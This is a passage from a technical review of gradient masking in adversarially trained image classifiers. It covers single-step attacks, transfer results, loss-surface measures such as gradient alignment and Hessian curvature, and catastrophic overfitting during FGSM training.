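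High accuracy on FGSM images can come from a leaked label, a reversed gradient or both, and accuracy alone does not always show which. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Step-LL images, so no perturbation in training used the true label. The network was still more accurate on FGSM images with a budget of 16 (95.2%) than on clean images (92.3%), although iterative FGSM with a budget of only 4 cut its accuracy to 9.2%. They attributed the high FGSM accuracy to a gradient that reverses a short distance from the image, so that a long step in the original direction lowers the loss.

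### Stronger attacks on the same network

Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on Step-LL images, and an Inception ResNet v2 model that they trained themselves in the same way. They attacked both models on 10,000 random test images with a budget of 16/256, using three attacks that do not use the true label: Step-LL, R+Step-LL and a two-step iterative version of Step-LL. R+Step-LL is R+FGSM aimed at the least likely class, and its random step used half of the budget in these tests.

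The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

| Network | Training | Clean | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3 | adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

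The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of Step-LL images, which roughly matches the 73.9% accuracy that Kurakin and colleagues measured. Replacing half of the gradient step with random noise raised the error to 64.8%. This attack needs no more gradients than Step-LL, so the network's apparent robustness did not extend to all single-step attacks.

The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinarily trained networks, so an improvement alone is not a sign of gradient masking. The size of the improvement is more informative. On Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate by 10.4 percentage points after ordinary training and 38.2 after adversarial training. On Inception ResNet v2, the increases were 5.6 and 16.1 points.

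### When a random step beats a gradient step

R+Step-LL and the two-step attack both finish with a gradient step from a point some distance from the image. To reach that point, R+Step-LL moves at random, while the two-step attack follows the gradient at the image. Following the gradient worked better by 6.3 percentage points on the ordinary Inception v3, as one would expect, but moving at random worked better by 6.5 points on the adversarially trained one. With 10,000 images, the sampling error in each rate is only about half a point.

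Following the gradient at the image worked worse than moving at random. If the gradient had merely become uninformative, the two should have worked about equally well, so it must have led the attack to points from which adversarial examples were harder to find. The slope at the original image does this in the one-pixel example, where it leads an attack into a region of low loss that short steps do not escape.

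The result did not hold for Inception ResNet v2. After adversarial training, the gradient step still beat the random step by 4.1 points, compared with 13.6 points on the ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues described the gradients of the defended Inception v3 as worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. That description does not fit the defended Inception ResNet v2, whose gradients seem to have lost only some of their usefulness.

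Adding a random start to FGSM does not always reveal the problem either. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8 and measured 90.9% accuracy under FGSM, 90.4% under FGSM with a random start and 0.0% under PGD. Label leaking may have contributed to the high FGSM accuracy, because FGSM used the true label in both training and testing.

More recent single-step methods can produce the same pattern. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) examined a CIFAR-10 network trained with one of them, FGSM-MEP. The network classified 82.76% of FGSM images correctly, but its accuracy was only 11.17% under 10-step PGD, 4.09% under 50-step PGD, and 0.01% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

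### Transferred attacks

To test the claim about black-box safety, Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL images on each of five networks and tried them on all five. In the table, rows are the target networks, columns are the networks used to compute the attack, and entries are error rates in percent. "Adv." marks adversarial training.

| Target | Inception v4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adv. | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception ResNet v2, adv. |
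|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 39.2 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| Inception v3 | 43.8 | 69.6 | 36.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| Inception v3, adv. | 36.3 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.8 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adv. | 31.0 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 30.6 | 21.4 |

Each ordinary network was most vulnerable to the attack computed on its own gradients, but for the two adversarially trained networks, that attack was the least effective of the five. Images computed on Inception v4 caused 36.3% error on the defended Inception v3, compared with 26.6% for images computed from its own gradients. An attacker with no knowledge of the defended network's parameters therefore did better than one who used Step-LL with full knowledge of them.

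As in Papernot and colleagues' test on digits, the higher success rate of the transferred attack is a sign of gradient masking.

Adversarial training still gave some protection. Both versions of Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images. The white-box Step-LL attack raised this by 47.6 points on the ordinary network and 4.6 on the defended one, so the defense reduced the increase by about 90%. The attack from Inception v4 raised it by 21.8 and 14.3 points, a reduction of about a third. Testing with white-box Step-LL alone would have greatly overstated the benefit.

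In a larger test with 20 transferred attacks, the strongest caused 40.8% error on the defended Inception v3 and 51.2% on the ordinary one. The most effective attacks were FGSM attacks, and the iterative ones transferred less well. Kurakin and colleagues were thus right about the iterative attacks of the time, but their conclusion failed because single-step attacks from other networks could fool the defended model.

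Iterative attacks soon became better at transferring as well. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest in which 91 untargeted attacks were run against 107 defences without access to their gradients. The winning attack added momentum to iterative FGSM, so each step followed a running average of past gradients instead of the latest one, and computed the gradients on eight networks at once. It fooled the defences on 78% of images on average, compared with 35% for plain FGSM. The team gave one of the eight networks, an adversarially trained Inception v3, a quarter of the weight of each of the others, perhaps because its gradients were less useful.

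The same team found that targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong class, did not transfer at all. The iterative least-likely attack may therefore transfer poorly partly because it is targeted, as well as because it takes many steps. In a note added to their paper in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that newer transferred attacks caused at least 78% error on all the ImageNet networks from the 20-attack test, including the defended ones.

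### Weak perturbations or specialised ones

The transfer table also contains the evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adversarial training weakens the attack itself. Adversarial images computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% error on Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for those computed on the adversarially trained version. On the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, the figures were 38.0% and 30.8%. Neither target had been trained on adversarial images, so neither could have learned to resist them or to infer labels from the perturbations.

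The results for R+Step-LL make the claim less certain. R+Step-LL perturbations computed on the defended Inception v3 caused 64.8% error on that network but only 23.2% on Inception v4, less than plain Step-LL perturbations did. Those computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 37.2% error on Inception v4. A perturbation computed on a defended network can evidently cause high error on that network and still transfer poorly. Poor transfer therefore does not prove that a perturbation is weak, because it may instead be specialised to networks with that kind of training.

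Na and colleagues found strong evidence of such specialisation. They trained 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks with and without Step-LL images, then transferred attacks between separately initialised copies with a perturbation budget of 16. The entries are accuracies in percent, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

| Target | FGSM from ordinary | FGSM from defended | Iterative FGSM from ordinary | Iterative FGSM from defended |
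|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.2 | 31.6 | 2.7 | 60.1 |
| Defended network | 66.7 | 82.7 | 55.8 | 28.5 |

Iterative attacks transferred well between two ordinary networks and between two defended ones, but much less well from one kind to the other. This also weakens the case for black-box safety, because an attacker who suspects that the target had single-step adversarial training can train a similar network, run an iterative attack on it and use the resulting examples against the target.

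FGSM images from the defended network were weaker against both targets than those from the ordinary network. Na and colleagues, like Tramèr and colleagues, took this as a sign that adversarial training turns the gradient towards less harmful perturbations. That would explain both results, but the error rates do not rule out a combination of two other causes. Specialisation could explain the weakness against the ordinary target, where the iterative attack lost even more of its strength. It is a poor explanation for the defended target, because iterative attacks did transfer between defended networks, but that target had trained on similar single-step images and may have learned to resist them.

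### Handwritten digits and input dropout

Digit classifiers had shown a mild form of this pattern in 2014. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images computed on an ordinary network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the images were computed on its own gradients. FGSM images computed on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the ordinary network, less than half the rate for images computed on the ordinary network.

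Tramèr and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests on MNIST with several network designs, training each on clean and FGSM images with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The table shows error rates, in percent, after adversarial training. The last column gives the error rate under the most effective FGSM attack they transferred from ordinary networks.

| Network | FGSM | R+FGSM | Best transferred FGSM |
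|---|---|---|---|
| A: convolutional | 2.2 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| B: convolutional, with input dropout | 11.6 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| B without input dropout | 4.3 | 40.6 | 17.9 |
| C: convolutional, with tanh units | 3.7 | 17.1 | 29.3 |
| D: fully connected | 25.5 | 47.5 | 32.1 |

R+FGSM and the best transferred attack were both more effective than white-box FGSM in every row except B with input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero each time the network trains on an image. For that network, FGSM was slightly more effective than R+FGSM and clearly more effective than any transferred attack.

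Removing the dropout layer restored the usual pattern. FGSM error fell from 11.6% to 4.3%, while R+FGSM error rose from 11.1% to 40.6%. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have preferred the version without dropout, although it was far more vulnerable to the other attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues suggested that the random mask makes the training perturbations more varied, so training would be less likely to make them all ineffective by distorting one gradient. However, input dropout brought little benefit to networks A, C and D, and dropout in later layers did not help. Input dropout also slowed training, which partly explains B's relatively high FGSM error. They did not try it on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) later built a training method around dropout and reported resistance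 to both single-step and multi-step attacks.

The MNIST tests did not include a white-box iterative attack, so they show only that the gradients of B with input dropout were not obviously misleading, not that the model was robust. Tramèr and colleagues also tried to prevent label leaking by computing FGSM from the class that the network predicted instead of the true label. But these networks predicted the true label for 97–99% of clean test images, so the two versions of FGSM were nearly always identical and the perturbation could still reveal the true label. The ImageNet tests are more convincing on this point because Step-LL aims at the least likely class.

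### What error rates leave open

The transfer results are strong evidence of gradient masking, but they are error rates, and a degenerate minimum is defined in terms of the loss. An error rate measures only how often the network's top prediction is wrong. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, but it could be many times larger. With 1,000 classes, the loss can also be high on a correctly classified image if the network spreads its probability over many wrong classes.

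Error rates also do not show what shape of the loss misleads the attack. A sharp bend close to the image would explain why a random first step helped so much on ImageNet, and Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss surface directly to look for one. A loss that rises and then falls farther out, as He and colleagues observed, would also defeat a full-length FGSM step.

The cause is even harder to establish from trained networks. In the ImageNet comparison, each adversarially trained network both trained on altered images and influenced how the attack altered them, while its ordinary counterpart did neither. The input dropout test comes closest here to a controlled experiment because it changed only one layer. But that layer affected both the perturbations in training and how the network learned from every image, so the result cannot separate the two effects.

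## Measuring the loss surface around the data

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the box. Researchers can measure how far a trained network's loss departs from linear there to check whether FGSM fails because the gradient at the image is misleading.

### The error of the linear approximation

Where the loss has second derivatives, a quadratic term improves the approximation:

$$L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

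Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to every pair of pixel values. FGSM uses only the first two terms, so the third is roughly its error. The eigenvalues of $H$ give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If none of them exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\delta^{\top}H\delta\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

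The bound on the error grows with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, while the linear term grows in proportion to the length. FGSM moves all $d$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$, which gives a squared length of $d\varepsilon^2$, the largest in the box. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, the squared length is about 3.0. A curvature of $\lambda = 1$ then permits an error of 1.5 in the loss, enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 90% to 20%.

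Curvature can defeat FGSM by making it overshoot. Write $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ for the FGSM direction. After a step of size $\alpha$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp .$$

If $p^{\top}Hp$ is negative, the loss peaks at $\alpha^* = \|g\|_1 / |p^{\top}Hp|$, a formula that *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses to choose step sizes. The loss returns to its starting value at $2\alpha^*$, so an attack with a larger budget makes the image easier to classify.

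Curvature can also raise the loss in directions that FGSM misses, because FGSM uses only the gradient. Along a direction perpendicular to the gradient, the linear term predicts no change in the loss, but if the curvature in that direction is positive, the loss still rises with the square of the distance.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

The Hessian needs care in ReLU networks. As long as no unit switches between passing on its input and returning zero, the class scores are linear in the pixel values and their second derivatives are zero. The cross-entropy loss adds curvature when it converts the scores into probabilities, but this curvature is never negative, so the loss cannot fall below its linear approximation between switches. If the loss rises along the gradient and then drops, the path must have crossed at least one kink, a point where a unit switches and the gradient jumps.

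An FGSM step can cross a great many kinks, and together they act like smooth curvature. Second derivatives at a single point do not register them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, therefore compared gradients at two points a finite distance $h$ apart, along a direction $z$:

$$Hz \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

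This difference includes the effect of every kink between the two points, although the result now depends on the choice of $h$.

The link between length and error also survives the kinks, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found on CIFAR-10. They took perturbations that moved every pixel value by 8/255 and reset varying fractions of the changes to zero. This left the maximum norm at 8/255 but shortened the Euclidean length. The linear approximation depended strongly on that length, both for an ordinary ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) and for one trained on PGD examples. The error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random signs. (Their printed expansion omits the factor of one half, which affects the size of the error but not how it grows.)

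They also traced the effect of kinks in a network with a single layer of four filters. After FGSM training stopped producing robustness, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies noise. This filter's units were mostly off on a clean image, but random noise within the budget switched nearly half of them on.

Counting the active units shows how this changes the gradient. Suppose that one filter dominates the network and all its output weights have the same size. If $A$ units are on at the clean image, $B$ at the noisy image and $C$ at both, the cosine between the two gradients is $C/\sqrt{AB}$. With 4 units on before the noise, 49 after it and 2 in common, the cosine is 2/14, or about 0.14. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.12 on their network. The gradients at the two images were nearly perpendicular, even though the images were very close together and the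 network was piecewise linear.

### The approximation ratio

Tramèr and colleagues measured the approximation ratio (single-step loss divided by iterative loss) for Step-LL on 1,000 random ImageNet test images and for FGSM on their MNIST networks.

| Network | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 19% | 7% |
| Inception ResNet v2 (ImageNet) | 17% | 8% |
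| A: convolutional (MNIST) | 17% | 0% |
| B: convolutional, with input dropout (MNIST) | 25% | 8% |
| B without input dropout (MNIST) | 23% | 1% |
| C: convolutional, with tanh units (MNIST) | 25% | 0% |
| D: fully connected (MNIST) | 49% | 16% |

The paper's percentages only make sense as ratios, with Step-LL reaching 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the defended one. The paper describes Step-LL as getting "within 19% of the optimum loss" on the ordinary network, which would normally mean that the attack reached at least 81% of the optimum. But it then treats the fall to 7% as a sign that the attack has become worse, and a later rise as an improvement.

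Even 19% seems low for an attack that fooled the ordinary Inception v3 on most images. The ratio is probably low because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so an iterative attack can keep raising it long after the network has misclassified the image. If Step-LL reaches a loss of 2 and the iterative attack reaches 10, the ratio is 20%, although the correct class has a probability of less than 14% in both cases. The ratio is therefore useful mainly in comparison with that of an ordinary network of the same design, and all seven comparisons go the same way.

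An iterative attack may miss the true maximum, so the true ratios can only be lower than those in the table. Iterative attacks also follow gradients, so masking may have weakened them on the defended networks. If it did, the real drop was larger.

Network D is nearly linear only compared with the other networks. Even on D, FGSM missed 84% of the loss that the iterative attack found.

### Direction and steepness

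A low ratio shows that the single-step attack misses most of the available loss, but doesn't explain why. The network might have memorised the training perturbations and still have an accurate gradient. Tramèr and colleagues therefore compared the directions of the perturbations. On Inception v3, the average cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 after ordinary training and 0.02 after adversarial training. If both perturbations change every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, their signs agree on 56.5% of the values at a cosine of 0.13 and 51% at 0.02, compared with 50% for random signs.

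Memorisation alone would not obviously cause such a drop. In a network with an accurate gradient, an iterative attack should start in roughly the same direction as the single-step attack and find high loss before reaching the memorised region.

The loss was steeper at the images on the defended Inception v3 than on the ordinary one, with an average gradient length of 0.17 compared with 0.10. A very flat loss can also make the gradient useless, because tiny slopes are easily lost among small irregularities, but these measurements suggest that flatness was not the cause here. The steeper slope pointed in a direction that had little in common with the one a stronger attack would follow.

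### Plots of the loss

To see the shape of the surface, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of the defended Inception v3 at points

$$x + a\,p + b\,q .$$

Here $p$ is the sign of the network's own gradient, and $q$ is a perpendicular direction taken from the gradient of another Inception network, whose adversarial examples transfer to the defended one. The loss curves sharply near the image, and the gradient there poorly reflects the shape of the wider surface. Plots for other ImageNet photographs and for MNIST network A show similar artefacts.

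Each of these plots covers two directions out of hundreds of thousands around one image, and one of the two was picked because it is harmful. Averages over many images are better evidence. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, followed the gradient away from CIFAR-10 images and averaged the loss along the way. The loss rose quickly and stayed high on undefended networks, and rose much less on robust ones. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply near the image and then fell rapidly.

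Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, found the same contrast with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. The average loss rose steadily with the size of the FGSM perturbation after PGD training, but not after FGSM training. They also plotted the loss surface along the gradient direction and a random direction, and it bent sharply near the data only in the FGSM-trained network.

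Teymourian and colleagues varied the FGSM step size on a network that had undergone catastrophic overfitting at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. When they stepped against the gradient, accuracy was instead high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network resists perturbations of some sizes and not others.

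Single-step attacks on these CIFAR-10 networks seem to fail at least partly because they overshoot, since a shorter step along the same gradient does more harm. Overshooting is a less natural explanation for the ImageNet results. Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 was about equally accurate under Step-LL at every budget they tested from 2 to 16, so none of these step lengths made the attack effective. This fits a gradient that points in a direction unhelpful to the attacker from the start.

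### Counting adversarial directions

FGSM takes the direction that raises a linear loss most, but many other directions would raise it too. Tramèr and colleagues used this to estimate how much of the space around an image is adversarial. They constructed sets of $k$ mutually perpendicular perturbations, all using the full budget and all partly aligned with the gradient. If the loss is linear, each perturbation in such a set raises it by an average of

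$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

and they proved that no set of $k$ perpendicular sign patterns can be more closely aligned with the signs of the gradient. With $k = 100$, each perturbation should gain a tenth as much as FGSM.

They searched for up to 100 such perturbations around each of 500 correctly classified ImageNet images. On the ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 adversarial directions. On the defended network, with a budget of 10 or more on the 0–255 scale, about 80% of the images had none, and most of the rest had at least 90.

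A robust network would also have no adversarial directions around most images, so the count alone cannot distinguish robustness from masking. For this network, however, a random first step raised the error rate to 64.8%, so many of the images without a gradient-aligned adversarial direction must have had adversarial examples elsewhere in the box. It is harder to explain why a fifth of the images still had so many gradient-aligned adversarial directions, which we would not expect if adversarial training had bent the loss in the same way around every image.

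### Gradient alignment and its relatives

Later researchers wanted measures that do not depend on running a strong attack. Gradient alignment, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the surrounding box:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d .$$

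Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point in the perturbation box around it. It equals 1 when the loss is linear throughout the box and is close to 0 when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. On an FGSM-trained ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during catastrophic overfitting. It also closely tracked the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations, which requires running an iterative attack to compute.

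High alignment means that the gradient is reliable, but the network may still not be robust. An untrained ResNet-18, whose predictions are useless, has an alignment of about 0.85. Because the measure samples random points, it can also miss curvature that an attacker could exploit. If the loss bends sharply in only a few directions, a random perturbation moves only slightly along each of them, so alignment may stay high even though an attack that follows those directions would reach the bend.

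PertAlign, from Teymourian and colleagues, replaces the random comparison point with the point that the attack reaches. Single-step training computes the gradients at both the start and the end of the attack anyway, so the measure costs almost nothing. For a small step $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they showed that

$$1 - \mathrm{PertAlign} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\big\|h_{\perp g}\big\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|},$$

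where $h_{\perp g}$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to the gradient. The formula follows from the quadratic approximation, in which the step changes the gradient from $g$ to $g + \alpha Hv$. Only the perpendicular part of that change turns the gradient. Curvature that merely shortens the gradient leaves PertAlign near 1, although this is how a peak in the FGSM direction begins. The measure reacts only once the step is long enough for the gradient to reverse.

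### Linearisation error

Gomes measured the error of the linear approximation directly. This linearisation error is the difference between the predicted class's true score at a perturbed image and the score estimated from the gradient, divided by the size of the true score. The table gives average values on CIFAR-10 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, along with two older measures.

| Network | Linearisation error | Cosine of FGSM and PGD | Gradient length |
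|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 5.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 3.85 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| FGSM-trained, after catastrophic overfitting | 3.37 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| FGSM-trained, still robust | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| PGD-trained | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The two FGSM-trained networks differ greatly on every measure, and the robust one resembles the PGD-trained network. Single-step training can thus produce as regular a loss surface as iterative training does.

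However, undefended networks have linearisation errors as high as that of the network with masked gradients. The cosine does not reliably separate them either, since it is almost the same after 100 epochs of ordinary training as after catastrophic overfitting. The combination of an irregular loss and high accuracy under FGSM distinguishes masking. The network with catastrophic overfitting classified 73% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 43% for the ordinary network trained for 100 epochs.

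Linearisation error is also unreliable when the true score is close to zero, because dividing by that score turns a modest error into a very large value. This may be why the average for the same overfitted network jumps to 148.5 at a budget of 16/255.

Across all the defences tested, the two measures that best tracked the gap between FGSM accuracy and accuracy under stronger attacks were the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations and the average cosine between successive PGD perturbations, which is low when the attack keeps changing direction. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, had intermediate FGSM–PGD cosines of 0.45 and 0.48. Their accuracy fell from 76.0% and 71.5% under FGSM to 39.0% under AutoAttack. These cases support Gomes's view that gradient masking is a matter of degree. The cosine values also depend on the architecture, so interpreting them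 for a new network requires comparison with a robust network of the same design.

### The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss using the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. On a version of CIFAR-10 with added patterns, this value was 100 times as large after FGSM training as after PGD training. It also rose steeply during FGSM training on the original images.

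The largest eigenvalue measures curvature along the most sharply curved direction, which an attack may not follow. If "largest" means most positive, it also omits the negative curvature that makes FGSM overshoot. Unlike a cosine, it changes with the scale of the loss, so a network can have a larger eigenvalue simply because its loss is steeper everywhere.

Its advantage is that it needs no iterative attack as a reference, which matters when that attack is too weak. On altered images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found networks that resisted even PGD but not AutoAttack. An approximation ratio computed with PGD would have made FGSM look better than it was on those networks.

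### Networks trained on iterative attacks

Training on iterative attacks has the opposite effect on the surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a normally trained ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs on examples from DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the nearest point at which the predicted class changes. They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random CIFAR-10 test images. A few eigenvalues were very large before the extra training and much smaller afterwards. The same happened on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

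The change also made FGSM nearly as effective as a long attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Extra training on DeepFool examples | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. When the loss is this close to linear, extra gradient steps add little to a single step. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature also rose from 0.43 to 0.90, so most of the remaining curvature lay along the direction a gradient attack already follows.

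This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since a linear loss is harmful only if it is also steep. In Gomes's measurements, the average gradient of the PGD-trained network was less than a third as long as that of the ordinary network trained for 100 epochs. Iterative training thus makes the loss both flatter and more linear, so perturbations within the budget can increase it only a little, and FGSM finds most of that increase.

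### Curvature as cause or symptom

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational and comes from fully trained networks. Sharp curvature may have made FGSM ineffective, which removed the pressure to stay robust. Alternatively, the network may have lost robustness for some other reason, and curvature then grew mainly afterward because nothing in FGSM training limited it. Either order of events could produce the same loss surface. Gomes also notes that a network with a non-linear loss is not necessarily vulnerable.

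Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested part of the causal claim by reducing curvature directly. They trained ordinary networks further on clean images, with a penalty on how much the gradient changed over a short step in the FGSM direction. With a budget of 8, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0.0% to 36.3% on ResNet-18, compared with 43.7% for PGD training. On WideResNet-28-10, it rose from 0.0% to 41.4%. A 100-step attack lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and the gradient-free attack SPSA did no better than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains.

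This is good evidence that a smoother loss helps make a network robust, but the penalty may have shrunk the gradients as well as reducing curvature. The difference between two gradients shrinks when both gradients do, and Gomes measured an average gradient length of 0.012 on a network trained with this penalty, lower than after PGD training. The experiment also doesn't show why single-step training produces curvature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that curvature also rises early in PGD training before levelling off, and argued that observation alone cannot identify what makes FGSM training fail.

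## Watching training runs: when and how robustness is lost

Researchers who attacked training checkpoints on CIFAR-10 found that FGSM-trained networks often become moderately robust over many epochs, then lose nearly all of that robustness within a single epoch.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this event catastrophic overfitting in 2020. The network overfits to the training attack rather than to the training images, so it continues to resist that attack while its accuracy under PGD drops to 0%. The drop occurs even on the training images, where a network with ordinary overfitting still does well.

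Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robustness on test images declines slowly late in adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a slight decline of this kind even when they prevented the sudden collapse with GradAlign, a penalty on low gradient alignment.

Wong and colleagues found that several choices make a collapse more likely, including starting FGSM at the original image, taking too large a step, and using certain learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs. They limited the damage by attacking one batch of training images with five-step PGD at the end of each epoch and stopping training if accuracy suddenly fell. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. With early stopping, accuracy was 71.14% on clean images and 38.86% under PGD. The network's robustness before the collapse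 was therefore real, but stopping in time to keep it lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

Catastrophic overfitting is an event in a training run that leaves a network resistant to FGSM but not to stronger attacks within the same perturbation budget. It therefore looks like the moment when training reaches a degenerate minimum, which is a state of the model. However, "minimum" also implies a low training loss, and researchers disagree about whether the loss falls as robustness collapses.

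### The collapse from one epoch to the next

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a budget of 8/255 and tracked several measures on the test set. Around epoch 23, they all changed together:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average FGSM loss was always at least 95% of the average PGD loss, compared with 7% for Step-LL on Tramèr and colleagues' defended Inception v3. For most of the run, FGSM therefore approximated the inner maximisation well, and training against it made the network robust.

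The same pattern appeared around epoch 6 in a network with a single layer of four filters. Its PGD loss grew about tenfold while its FGSM loss decreased. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, by Kim, Lee and Lee, describes a more extreme form, in which FGSM accuracy rises to 100% as PGD accuracy falls to zero.

ImageNet fits this pattern less well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse there during FGSM training with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and gradient alignment decreased gradually. With 6/255, alignment and PGD accuracy dropped after three epochs if FGSM had a random start, but not if it started at the original image. On CIFAR-10, random starts had usually delayed the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

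Robustness can also drop briefly and then return. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi et al., 2021) describes earlier work that tested networks between batches and found such drops even in successful runs. A lasting collapse may then be a failure to recover from one of these common drops.

### Why training starts well

FGSM training could not have made these networks robust if their gradients had been misleading from the start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, in a simple case, they are not. Their Lemma 2 covers an untrained network with one layer of $m$ filters, each applied to $k$ patches of the image. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero, and the biases are zero. As $k$ and $m$ grow without limit, the gradient alignment is at least

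$$\max\Big\{\,1-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\Big[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|_2,\,z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\Big]^{1/2},\;\; 0.5\Big\},$$

where $w$ is a random filter and $z$ a random image patch.

The bound of 0.5 follows from counting active units, as in the four-filter network. Because the filters are random and independent, their gradients are perpendicular on average, and the alignment is again $C/\sqrt{AB}$. $A$ is the share of units that are on at the clean image, $B$ the share that are on at the noisy image, and $C$ the share that are on at both. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so $A$ and $B$ are both one half. A unit that is on at the clean image has a positive input. The noise is as likely to raise that input as to lower it, so it switches the unit off at most half the time. $C$ is therefore at least one quarter, and the alignment is at least $\tfrac14/\tfrac12 = 0.5$.

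This argument works for noise of any size. The other term in the bound is close to 1 when the budget is small compared with a typical filter's response to a patch. In simulations with 100 patches, four filters and budgets up to a tenth of the pixel range, the alignment was between 0.7 and 1.0.

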